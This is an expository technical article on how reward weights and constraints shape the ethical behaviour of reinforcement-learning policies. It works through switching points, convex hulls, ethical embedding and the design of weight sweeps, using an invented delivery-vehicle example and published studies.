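# Testing how reward weights shape the ethical behaviour of reinforcement-learning policies

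## What is a reward weight, and what does a sensitivity analysis test?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots, driving systems and language models. To make a program behave ethically as well as do its job, they usually subtract points for harm, and someone has to decide how many points to subtract for each kind. These numbers are the reward weights. A sensitivity analysis varies the weights, along with other training choices, and measures how much the resulting behaviour depends on them.

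The program is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes three signals that pass between them: states, actions and rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment. For a driving agent, it might include the car's speed and the positions of nearby pedestrians. The agent responds with an action, such as braking, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a trip, a game or a patient's stay in intensive care.

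The agent learns to maximise its return, the total reward of an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. This gives the agent a reason to hurry. Discounting also reduces the penalty for delayed harm. An injury that comes 100 steps after the action that caused it enters the return at about 37% of its stated penalty, whether or not the designer intended later victims to count for less.

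Whatever the reward leaves out has no influence on the policy. Craftax is a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and advances through a series of technologies. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley observe in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) that an agent that earns points only for progress in the game will cut down every tree or slaughter harmless animals if doing so raises its score slightly.

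### Ethics as a term in the sum

The simplest remedy is to write the harm into the reward:

R = r_task − w₁·h₁ − w₂·h₂

Here r_task is the reward for doing the job, h₁ and h₂ measure two categories of harm, such as injuries to pedestrians and injuries to passengers, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. The weights work as exchange rates. If w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 5, one injured pedestrian counts the same as two injured passengers or the loss of ten points of task reward.

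Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon work through a small case in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*. A car's owner is in no hurry, thrifty and prone to back pain, and so puts a weight of 0.1 on speed, 0.5 on saving money and 0.4 on comfort. At a speed bump, braking scores −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 on those three objectives, and accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1. The weighted sums are 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the car brakes. If the owner moves 0.2 of the weight from comfort to speed, the sums become 0.5 for braking and 1.2 for accelerating, so the car accelerates. A switching point, which is a weight at which the best policy changes, lies somewhere between the two settings.

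A weight's effect depends on the unit of the quantity it multiplies. If one team counts injuries singly and another scores each injury at up to 100 severity points, the same weight can make an injury count up to 100 times as much in the second team's reward. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that moral objectives typically have no common scale, so any sum of them is sensitive to how each one is scaled. In the Craftax study, each violation subtracts ten points before weighting, so sweeping the ethical weight from 0.1 to 10 varies the penalty from 1 to 100 points per violation.

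Some designers try to prevent trade-offs by making one penalty very large. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a driving agent whose reward is a weighted sum of three terms: basic safety rules at 0.3, a model of human moral judgements at 0.7, and explicit ethical rules at 0 or 1, with 0 as the default. The explicit rules include a penalty of −100, which is large enough, according to the paper, that no weighting would lead the policy to deliberately use pedestrians as obstacles. But at the default weight of 0, the penalty has no effect. A large penalty is also less effective when an action only risks harm, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100 points reduces the average reward by a tenth of a point, which a small gain in speed can outweigh. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against encoding hard clinical exclusions only as large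 negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them away.

Designers can also keep the components apart. The reward at each step is then a vector, a list with one entry per objective, and so is the return:

**r** = (r_task, −h₁, −h₂)  and  **v** = **r**₀ + γ·**r**₁ + γ²·**r**₂ + …

A utility function turns the vector return into one number that training can maximise, and the weighted sum is the simplest such function. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the weighted sum is easy to implement, since it reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning, but that it may fail to capture the intended behaviour. One reason is that some sensible compromises are not optimal under any weights. Suppose one policy scores 10 and 0 on two objectives, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. For any pair of weights that add up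 to one, the better of the two extremes scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4, so a sweep over every possible weight would not find the compromise.

The reward vector is useful to an auditor even when training uses the sum of its entries. Vamplew and colleagues describe giving each value or each stakeholder its own entry, which keeps harm to passengers and harm to pedestrians visible as separate numbers. How finely the designer splits the vector matters. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 study of a simulated bridge, computes the smallest ethical weight at which the best policy is guaranteed to be ethically optimal, and gets 3.56 over the whole state space. But its ethical entry already combines a signal about pushing with a signal about rescue. The weight therefore sets the balance between ethics and the task, while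 the balance between the two duties stays as the designer set it.

### Ethics as a limit

The main alternative to a price is a cap. The designer defines a cost C, such as the number of violations in an episode, sets a cost limit d, and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect it:

maximise E[R]  subject to  E[C] ≤ d

E[·] stands for the average over episodes. The usual way to solve this is to fold the limit back into the objective with a Lagrangian multiplier λ, which training adjusts as it goes:

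maximise E[R] − λ·(E[C] − d),  with  λ ← max(0, λ + η·(Ĉ − d))

Ĉ is the average cost measured in recent episodes and η is a step size. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) start λ at 1 and set η to 0.035. With a limit of 25 and a measured cost of 45, the rule raises λ to 1.7, so the next round of training penalises cost more heavily. If the cost then falls to 15, λ drops to 1.35. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) use this method for their driving agent, EthicAR. They calculate a cost from collision probability and severity of harm, and use a multiplier to keep it below a threshold.

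When λ is fixed, the term λ·d is constant and does not affect the choice of policy. The remaining objective, E[R] − λ·E[C], is the weighted sum again, with λ as the weight. Setting a cap helps because the designer does not have to guess that weight, and Spoor and colleagues found that the best multiplier varied with both the task and the limit. The designer still makes an ethical judgement in choosing d and defining C. If C combines several harms, its definition determines how they are weighed against each other. A designer who wants to cap harm to passengers and harm to pedestrians separately needs two costs, two limits and two multipliers.

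Both designs appear in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) of work published before January 2024. In its tables, 22 papers change the reward function to encourage ethical behaviour and 8 change the policy function. Sorted by type of method, 13 papers use multi-objective reinforcement learning, which has a vector reward, and 3 use constrained or safe reinforcement learning. The review gives the number of papers analysed as 62 in one place and 48 in another, so percentages would be unreliable, but extra reward terms were clearly the more common choice.

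### What an analyst can vary

Machine-learning papers also use the word "weights" for the numbers inside a neural network, but "network parameters" is less ambiguous. Training sets these parameters. Spoor and colleagues' policy networks have two hidden layers of 512 units, with 262,144 parameters for the connections between those layers alone. Reward weights are a few numbers that a person sets to define which policy counts as good.

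Hyperparameters are settings that the engineer fixes before training, such as the learning rate (0.0003 for the networks in that study) or the number of experiences in each update (1,024). They affect how well the algorithm searches for a good policy. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. It is arbitrary, but it can have a large effect. Spoor and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, with ten seeds, using one fixed multiplier and a cost limit of 400. The average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428. An analyst who trains only one agent at each weight and sees a difference cannot tell whether the weight or the seed produced it.

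The distinction between reward weights and hyperparameters is not always clear. Engineers class the discount factor as a hyperparameter, yet it changes how much a delayed harm counts. The Lagrangian multiplier is a reward weight, but its starting value and step size are hyperparameters. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a software library, warns that the method is sensitive to both. The agent may earn little reward if these settings are too high and may break the limit if they are too low. A sensitivity analysis that varies only the weights in the formula can therefore miss a technical setting with ethical consequences.

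### Return, policy and harm

In a weight sweep, researchers train or run agents at a series of weight settings and compare them. The sweep can show whether the return, the policy, or the distribution of harm changes, but whether one changes does not reliably predict whether the others do.

Training software reports the return by default, but the return is the least informative of the three here because changing the weights changes what it measures. Under the new weights, the car accelerates at the speed bump instead of braking, and the comfort score of an owner with a bad back falls from 2.1 to −1. Yet a chart of returns would show a slight improvement, because the best available score rises from 1.0 under the old weights to 1.2 under the new ones.

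A sensitivity analysis can compare the policies that different reward weights produce. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that sensitivity to reward definitions should be a primary analysis, because a study in which small changes produce qualitatively different policies has found a specification problem, not the best policy. Policies are not always this sensitive. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which simulates people's arm movements at a computer, found hardly any difference between distance weights spanning three orders of magnitude, as long as the reward had no term for physical effort. When the reward included that term, too large an effort weight made the simulated user fail the task. Robustness to a wide range of values for one weight is therefore not evidence of robustness to another weight.

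A car can also change its policy harmlessly by taking a different but equally safe route, while a barely visible change, such as braking half a second later at a single crossing, can be serious. An ethical audit needs to establish who suffers which harm, how much of it and in how many episodes. Averages hide much of this. An agent that commits one violation in each of 100 episodes has the same mean as an agent that commits none in 90 episodes and ten in each of the other 10. The worst-decile mean, also written CVaR at 10%, is the average harm in the worst tenth of episodes. It is 1 for the first agent and 10 for the second.

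In the Craftax experiments, Singh and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast among trained agents. They compared four training methods with similar mean return and mean violations. At matched return, with a budget of one violation per episode, the worst-decile mean was 1.04 violations for a method that applies the budget inside every episode, 1.14 for a Lagrangian multiplier and 2.20 for a weighted sum. The expected value of a weighted sum depends only on the average of each component, so training on it does not favour an even spread of violations over an uneven one with the same average.

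The same indifference applies between people. If a reward puts equal weight on injuries to cyclists and injuries to drivers, a policy that injures five of each scores the same as one that injures nine cyclists and one driver, and which policy training produces may depend on the random seed. This is one source of unintended bias, where a group or harm category fares worse at some setting without anyone having chosen that result. Suppose a designer doubles the weight on pedestrian injuries and passenger injuries go up. The rise is an unintended bias if the designer simply wanted a safer car, but not if they had decided beforehand to protect pedestrians even if more passengers were injured. An auditor can distinguish these cases only with a record of what the designer wanted, and such records are scarce. Vishwanath and colleagues report that most of the algorithms they surveyed do not specify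 who decides right from wrong.

A failure mode is a fault in how the settings affect the behaviour, regardless of who is harmed. It can be an abrupt change, where a small change in a weight flips the policy, so a small error in choosing the weight has large consequences. It can also be a penalty that has no effect. For example, in the Craftax dilemma about killing harmless animals, a kill earns about 2.5 points of game reward. An ethical weight of 0.1 makes the penalty one point, so if the game reward has a weight of one, the agent still gains about 1.5 points from each kill.

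Rare severe episodes are a failure mode too, and the hardest to catch, because finding them takes many trials. If one episode in a thousand ends in serious harm, a test of 100 episodes will miss such episodes entirely about nine times in ten. A test of 2,400, roughly the number Singh and colleagues ran at each setting, would still miss them about one time in eleven.

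## At which weights does the best policy change?

The best policy changes at weights where two policies tie for the highest score. When there are only a few policies, we can find these weights with simple algebra. Suppose a delivery company can choose between three policies for its vehicle. Fast keeps up its speed and brakes late. Swerve is nearly as quick but steers away from pedestrians, often into the cycle lane. Slow drives slowly everywhere. The figures below are invented, and injuries are per 1,000 trips.

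| Policy | Task score | Pedestrian injuries (P) | Cyclist injuries (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Swerve | 95 | 1 | 6 |
| Slow | 80 | 1 | 1 |

The company chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum:

score = task − w_p·P − w_c·C

With the cyclist weight w_c fixed at 1 and a pedestrian weight of w_p, the scores are 96 − 4w_p for Fast, 89 − w_p for Swerve and 79 − w_p for Slow. Fast is the best policy when w_p is below 7/3 (about 2.33), and Swerve is the best above that. For example, Fast beats Swerve by 88 to 87 at w_p = 2, and Swerve beats Fast by 86 to 84 at w_p = 3. When the best policy changes from Fast to Swerve, pedestrian injuries drop from 4 to 1 and cyclist injuries rise from 4 to 6. This is a harm transfer, a change of setting that lowers one harm category and raises another. Because total injuries fall from 8 to 7, a safety report that gave only the total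 would show an improvement.

Changing w_p has no effect unless it crosses the switching point. Raising it from 0 to 2.3 prevents no injuries, and neither does raising it from 2.4 to a million. Swerve and Slow injure the same number of pedestrians, so Swerve stays ten points ahead of Slow however large w_p becomes.

Now suppose the company responds to the cyclist injuries by raising w_c while keeping w_p at 3. The scores are 88 − 4w_c for Fast, 92 − 6w_c for Swerve and 77 − w_c for Slow. Swerve is best until w_c reaches 2. Fast is then best again until w_c passes 11/3 (about 3.67), when Slow becomes best. The switch from Swerve to Fast reduces cyclist injuries from 6 to 4 but returns pedestrian injuries to 4, so the heavier penalty increases total injuries from 7 to 8.

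If the company always finds the best policy, raising the weight on a harm never increases that harm. As w_c grows, one policy can overtake another only if it injures fewer cyclists. The other harms can rise or fall.

Because the best policy changes only at certain weights, testing a small change in a weight is unreliable. Raising w_c from 1 to 1.1 changes nothing, while raising it from 1.9 to 2.1 quadruples pedestrian injuries. Widely spaced tests can also mislead. Comparing w_c = 1 with w_c = 4 would show cyclist injuries falling from 6 to 1 and pedestrian injuries staying at 1, but would miss the range in between where pedestrian injuries are much higher.

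### Changing two weights at once

Comparing the policies in pairs gives the best one for every combination of the two weights:

- Fast is best where 3w_p − 2w_c ≤ 5 and w_p + w_c ≤ 20/3.
- Swerve is best where 3w_p − 2w_c ≥ 5 and w_c ≤ 3.
- Slow is best where w_p + w_c ≥ 20/3 and w_c ≥ 3.

On a chart with one weight on each axis, these form three regions whose straight borders meet at w_p = 11/3 and w_c = 3. Analysts who vary one weight at a time can miss a nearby border. With both weights at 3, Fast is best, and it stays best if either weight alone moves up or down by 0.5. If both weights rise to 3.5, Slow overtakes it by 73 to 72.

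The formula also gives the task score a weight, set to 1. Multiplying all three weights by ten multiplies every score by ten and doesn't change the ranking, so in theory only the ratios between weights matter. An analyst can therefore fix one weight and vary the others without missing any policy. Doubling only the two injury weights, from 2 to 4 each, changes their ratio to the task weight and makes Slow the best policy instead of Fast. In practice, the overall size of the rewards can also affect how well a training algorithm learns.

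### Policies that no weights select

Suppose the engineers add a fourth policy, Careful, with a task score of 89, 2.5 pedestrian injuries and 2.7 cyclist injuries. None of the others beats it on every measure, because Fast injures more pedestrians and cyclists, Swerve injures more cyclists, and Slow gets less done. Even so, Careful is another sensible compromise that is never the best policy, whatever the weights.

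To see why, imagine the company tosses a coin before each trip and uses Fast on heads and Slow on tails. On average, this mix has a task score of 90 and 2.5 injuries of each kind, so it is at least as good as Careful on all three counts. Its score is 1 + 0.2w_c higher than Careful's and is the average of the scores of Fast and Slow. So for any weights that are not negative, at least one of those two must score at least as high as the mix, and therefore higher than Careful.

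The same argument can be made geometrically by plotting each policy as a point, with one axis for the task score and one for each kind of injury, counted as a negative number. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. The policy with the highest weighted sum is the point farthest in the direction set by the weights, which is always on the hull's surface. Careful lies inside the surface. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, "convex hull" usually means only the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights.

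The company might still have good reasons to want Careful. It may be unwilling to decide by coin toss how dangerously its vehicle drives, and the average does not help a cyclist hit on a Fast trip. Maximising the weighted sum also does not reliably produce the mix, which is optimal only at weights where Fast and Slow tie for first place. At all other weights, the company gets one extreme or another.

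A policy on the hull can also be hard to find if it is best only for a narrow range of weights. If Careful had a task score of 91 and the two injury weights were equal, it would be the best policy only when both were between about 3.21 and 3.44. A sweep over whole numbers would go from Fast at 3 to Slow at 4 and miss Careful.

### Regions of reward in a known decision process

Real agents have far more policies to choose from. An agent with five possible actions in each of 16 states has 5¹⁶ policies, or about 153 billion, even if it never acts at random. Comparing every pair is impractical, but the regions still have flat borders.

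The standard model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, express a policy's expected return in terms of how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. They multiply each frequency by the matching reward and add up the results. The frequencies depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards, so the return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, just as Fast's score is linear in w_p and w_c.

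To confirm that a policy is optimal, it is enough to check that no single departure from it would help. In every state s, taking some action a once and then going back to the policy must not increase the expected return:

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ·Σ T(s,a,s′)·V(s′)

V(s) is the policy's expected return from state s, r(s,a) is the immediate reward, and T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states. Since V is linear in the rewards, each check is a linear inequality. Oh and Kim take this result, which they call the reward optimality condition, from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's (2000) work on inferring rewards from behaviour. For the agent with 16 states and five actions, the condition consists of at most 80 inequalities.

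Together, the inequalities define a convex region of rewards with flat sides, so a policy that is optimal at two weight settings is also optimal at every setting on the straight line between them. If an analyst can solve the process exactly and finds the same policy at both ends of a range, they can rule out a switch in between. Finding the same number of injuries at both ends is weaker evidence, as the pedestrian injuries at w_c = 1 and w_c = 4 showed.

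Oh and Kim use these regions to find every policy that is optimal for some allowed reward. Their algorithm starts at an arbitrary reward, solves for the best policy and computes the borders of its region. It then steps just across each border, solves again, and continues until it finds no new policies. They wanted to choose one policy that is robust across a set of possible rewards, but the method also finds every border where the best policy changes.

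Many different policies can each be optimal at some setting of the weights. In randomly generated problems with 16 states, five actions and two adjustable dimensions of reward, an average of about 30 policies were optimal for at least one setting. With 64 states and three dimensions the average was 1,252, and a fourth dimension raised it to 10,697. Each extra harm category with its own weight adds a dimension, so a designer who separates harms more finely may face many more points at which the best policy changes.

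The borders are flat only if the analyst knows the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and often those are estimates too. In *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry*, Chan and Maaz (2024) study models of disease and treatment in which both rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain. Comparing treatments then involves polynomial inequalities, whose borders can curve. Their algorithm describes the borders exactly, and a case study with synthetic data shows how an analyst using a grid of test points can misjudge them.

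The delivery example is also sensitive to its injury estimates. If Swerve actually injures five cyclists per 1,000 trips instead of the estimated six, then with w_p at 3, Swerve is best until w_c reaches 3.75 and Slow is best after that, so the range in which Fast returned disappears. An error of one injury per 1,000 trips would therefore change which policies appear in a sweep over the same weights.

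### The smallest weight that guarantees ethical behaviour

Some designers need only one point on the map: the weight above which the best policy is always ethical. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how to calculate it, and call the process ethical embedding. They give the agent a reward of

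R₀ + w_e·(R_N + R_E)

R₀ is the task reward, R_N penalises breaking moral norms, and R_E rewards praiseworthy acts. A policy counts as ethical if no other policy does better on either norms or praiseworthy acts. Of the ethical policies, the designer wants one with the highest task return. The problem is to find the smallest ethical weight w_e above which only such policies are optimal.

If at least one ethical policy exists, a large enough weight on ethical value makes the best policy ethical. Every unethical policy has lower ethical value than an ethical one, so a large enough weight makes this shortfall outweigh any advantage in the task. A finite decision process has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a largest weight among those needed to rule out each unethical one, and any weight above it rules them all out.

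The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the policies that are best for some positive value of w_e, with the task weight fixed at 1. This is the relevant part of the convex hull.
2. From these, take the policy with the highest ethical value and the runner-up.
3. Find the weight at which the two tie. Any larger weight guarantees the ethical policy.

The delivery example shows why the first step matters. If all injuries count equally as violations of a norm, Slow has 2, Swerve 7 and Fast 8. Swerve comes second on ethics and ties with Slow at a weight of 3, but Fast is ahead of both at that weight, by 76 to 74. With equal injury weights Swerve is never the best policy, so the first step removes it. The best policy changes where Slow and Fast tie, at a weight of 10/3.

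Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test the method on the Public Civility Game, in which an agent on a small grid finds rubbish blocking its path. It can push the rubbish aside, possibly onto another agent, or take it to a bin. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and every other step costs 1. Hitting the other agent costs 10 ethical points, and using the bin earns 10. Three policies are optimal for some ethical weight:

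| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when w_e is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The last switching point is 0.7, which is the difference in task return between Ethical and Regimented (0.84) divided by the difference in ethical return (1.2). The researchers set the weight to 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. In fewer than 1,500 episodes, the agent's returns settled at 0.59 and 2.4, equal to those of the Ethical policy. The researchers did not train agents at lower weights, so the experiment confirms the behaviour above the last switching point but not the two switches.

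The weights at which the best policy changes also depend on the discount factor γ, which was 0.7. The returns in the table fit a simple account of the three policies. Unethical reaches the goal in four steps and hits the other agent half the time. Ethical always uses the bin and takes six steps. Regimented never hits anyone, and half the time it saves a step by leaving the rubbish out of the bin. If that account is right, Regimented and Ethical tie at a weight of 2.1 − 2γ. Raising γ to 0.9 would then lower the weight at which they tie from 0.7 to 0.3, with the same rewards.

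*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022), a later version of the work by Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, uses the same game with ethical rewards one-tenth the size. The switching points become 5.2 and 7, and the suggested weight becomes 7.1. But the article's description of the training gives the weight as 0.71. With the new rewards, that weight would make the Unethical policy optimal, so a developer who copied both would get the wrong behaviour. The agent in the article learned the Ethical policy, so the figure is probably left over from the earlier scale.

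### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee depends on what counts as ethical. If the policy that best respects the norms differs from the one that does the most good, no policy meets the definition and the theorem does not apply. Under the stricter definition in the 2022 article, an ethical policy must also never incur a penalty for breaking a norm. If every injury breaks a norm, none of the delivery company's policies qualifies, because even Slow injures two people per 1,000 trips. Driving always carries some risk, so a designer would have to define the norm in terms of acceptable risk instead.

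The required weight can also depend heavily on where the agent starts. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* used this method to get its weight of 3.56, which is enough for every state of the simulated bridge, where an agent delivers a package and should rescue people who fall into the water. From the usual starting position alone, 0.53 is enough. The state that needs the highest weight is one in which the agent has almost reached its destination and must turn back for a rescue. An auditor who considered only the usual starting position could therefore approve a weight far too small for that state.

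Changes to the map also moved the threshold. From 1.95, the weight rose to 2.2 when the spot where people fell in was moved, and to 2.49 when a person blocking one bridge was moved to the other. The study calculated a new weight and retrained the agent after each change. The old weight was no longer guaranteed to work, but the study did not test whether retraining with it would have worked.

Even when the guarantee holds, it may be stricter than a designer wants. In another version of the simulation, a person needs help getting out of the water but is in no danger of drowning. The agent could deliver its package on the way by taking a slightly longer route, but it goes straight to the person because the guarantee puts ethical return ahead of any gain in the task. The study argues that the detour would probably be morally permissible. A smaller weight might allow the detour, but the designer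 would lose the guarantee.

With several moral values, the designer has to rank them too. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method using linear programming, a way to optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints. Its example is a self-driving car with three values: safety, comfort and achievement, which stands for the car's own task. The car learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks the values.

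The delivery vehicle shows how much the lower ranks can matter. A company that truthfully says pedestrian safety is its highest priority rules out Fast, but its choice between Slow and Swerve depends on what it ranks second. If it ranks cyclists second, it gets Slow, with one cyclist injury, and if it ranks the task second, it gets Swerve, with six.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that a fixed ranking gives moral considerations the same relative importance in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other circumstances a promise might outweigh a child's welfare. They also question treating achievement as a moral value, since ranking it above another value can train the agent to put its own task before ethics. These objections concern which behaviour the designer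 should ask for, so calculating the weights correctly cannot answer them.

### Why the methods do not carry over to large neural policies

Ethical embedding and Oh and Kim's algorithm both need a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a street allow about a billion states, and a camera image contains far more information. Even on a seven-by-seven grid, the bridge study had to estimate its list of states by sampling. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four people, calculating the ethical weight took longer than the two-hour limit.

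The bridge study also says that ethical embedding works only when each action has one possible outcome. The original theorem covers any finite decision process, and the Public Civility Game includes a random first step, so the restriction may come from the software or the calculation method. According to the study, extending the method to random environments would probably require much more computation and remove the formal guarantee.

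Even a perfect map would describe only optimal policies. Ethical embedding guarantees ethical behaviour if training finds the optimum, but a large neural network may not find it. In the Public Civility Game at a weight of 0.71, the Ethical policy scores about 2.294 and the Regimented policy 2.282. Q-learning with a separate estimate for every state and action can detect that difference in a tiny game, but a neural network whose estimates were off by 1% could easily rank the wrong policy higher. A larger weight would widen the gap, but the designer would still need to test what the network had learned.

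An auditor can still apply part of the method to agents that already exist, by measuring the task score and injuries of several trained policies and calculating the weights at which one overtakes another, as for Fast, Swerve and Slow. This shows which of those policies is best at a given set of weights. Finding out what policy training would produce at new weights requires running the training with them.

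## How are the weights varied, and how many training runs does it take?

Every weight setting needs its own training runs, so an analyst has to decide which settings are worth the cost.

### Setting up a sweep

Only the ratios between weights matter, so the analyst first fixes one weight, usually the task weight, at 1. This leaves one fewer dimension to sweep.

Each of the other weights needs a range and a reason for choosing it. The range can be based on the agents' behaviour, in which case it might run from a weight so low that the penalty makes no difference to one so high that the agent abandons the task. It can also be based on disagreement between people. If the engineers would trade one injury for 5 points of task reward and a cyclists' group would insist on 50, the range should include both. The choice of range can decide the result, because a narrow range makes almost any system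 look stable. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, warn that modellers may adjust the assumed uncertainty in their inputs until the output is convenient, and they want auditors to check for this.

Within the range, each value should be a fixed multiple of the one before, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the penalty for a harm, while going from 101 to 102 hardly changes it, so evenly spaced values would waste most of the runs at the top of the range. If each value is double the one before, covering a range as wide as the Craftax study's, from 0.1 to 10, takes eight values.

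A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the analyst adds a setting with no penalty as a baseline. The baseline can also expose sign errors. *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) describes one in software that schedules satellite beams. The software already subtracted the penalties, so negative weights turned them into rewards, and the bug remained through four rounds of experiments.

For each weight setting, the analyst trains several agents that differ only in their random seed. The weights stay constant during training, and every agent gets the same number of steps. Fixing the number of episodes instead would be less fair, because a poor agent can take thousands of steps in one episode and so gain far more experience. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, so the five seeds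 used in the examples below are a low number.

Analysts usually keep the hyperparameters fixed too, which can make the results misleading. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) found that good reward weights and good hyperparameters depend on each other. An agent may fail at a high weight only because its learning rate suited a lower weight.

Finally, the analyst scores every agent in one common environment, using measures independent of the reward it trained with, such as injuries per 1,000 trips. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show why the training penalty is a poor measure. They trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing a stop line on red, and tested them in CARLA, a separate driving simulator. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected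 from one model, the car had gone around the stop line by using the oncoming lane, which incurred no penalty in training. A test that reused the training penalty would have missed those violations.

The other 84% came mostly from a difference in definitions. CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the junction, even if the car has already crossed the stop line. Because a common test has its own rules, the analyst needs to check what the violations were before attributing them to the weights.

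### One weight at a time, or every combination

The design that takes the fewest training runs changes one weight at a time and keeps the others at a central value. *ProSR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about images, is a typical example. It tests two reward weights at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 each, gets average benchmark scores between 68.5 and 69.3, and concludes that the method is reasonably stable. But it never moves both weights from their central values at once. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of methods for valuing flexible investments, calls one-at-a-time testing the simplest and most common kind of sensitivity analysis, and says its crucial limitation is that it misses joint effects.

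The delivery company example shows what such a test can miss. Suppose the company tries pedestrian and cyclist weights of 1, 2 and 4, the same fourfold range as in *ProSR*. The table gives the best policy for each combination of weights, with cyclist injuries per 1,000 trips in brackets.

| | w_c = 1 | w_c = 2 | w_c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **w_p = 1** | Fast (4) | Fast (4) | Fast (4) |
| **w_p = 2** | Fast (4) | Fast (4) | Fast (4) |
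| **w_p = 4** | Swerve (6) | Swerve (6) | Slow (1) |

Changing one weight at a time from the centre covers only the middle row and the middle column. The company would see Fast four times and Swerve once, and would conclude that the cyclist weight has no effect and that a high pedestrian weight is bad for cyclists. It would never see Slow, the safest policy, which needs both weights at 4.

The gap widens as the number of weights grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible settings as a cube around a central setting. Moving one input at a time from the centre never reaches the corners, because every tested point lies within a sphere that just touches the cube's faces. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25%. The tested points cover even less, since they form a thin cross inside the sphere.

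A full grid includes combinations in which several weights are at their extremes, but it takes many more runs than changing one weight at a time. Three harm weights at five levels each make 5³ = 125 combinations, and five seeds for each make 625 runs. Changing one weight at a time takes the central setting plus four others for each weight, which is 13 settings and 65 runs. If a run lasts three hours, the grid takes 1,875 hours (about 78 days) on a single machine, and the one-at-a-time design takes 195 hours (about 8 days). A fourth harm weight would raise the grid to 3,125 runs but add only 20 runs to the one-at-a-time design.

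Modellers have reasons besides saving compute to change one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues note that the results are easy to interpret, that modellers trust their central setting, and that models crash more often when several inputs change together. But these crashes are a reason to change several inputs together, because they reveal errors that would otherwise stay hidden.

A compromise is to repeat the one-at-a-time test from several random starting points, as in the Morris method. With three weights, each starting point needs four settings: the start itself and one step in each weight. With five seeds per setting, ten starting points take 200 runs, or 600 hours. If raising a weight lowers harm from one starting point but increases it from another, the effect depends on the starting values of the weights, and the analyst knows where to test further.

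### Sobol indices

Variance-based analysis measures how much each weight matters when all of them vary. The analyst treats the weights as independent random draws from their ranges, trains agents at the sampled settings and records a harm measure y. The variance of y describes how much the harm differs between settings, and Sobol indices divide that variance among the weights.

The first-order index of a weight w_i is

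S_i = V(E[y | w_i]) / V(y)

E[y | w_i] is the average harm at one value of w_i, taken over all values of the other weights. The numerator is the variance of this average as w_i changes. The total index is

T_i = E[V(y | w_~i)] / V(y)

where w_~i stands for all the weights except w_i. To calculate it, the analyst holds the other weights fixed, measures how much the harm still varies with w_i, and averages the result over all settings of the others.

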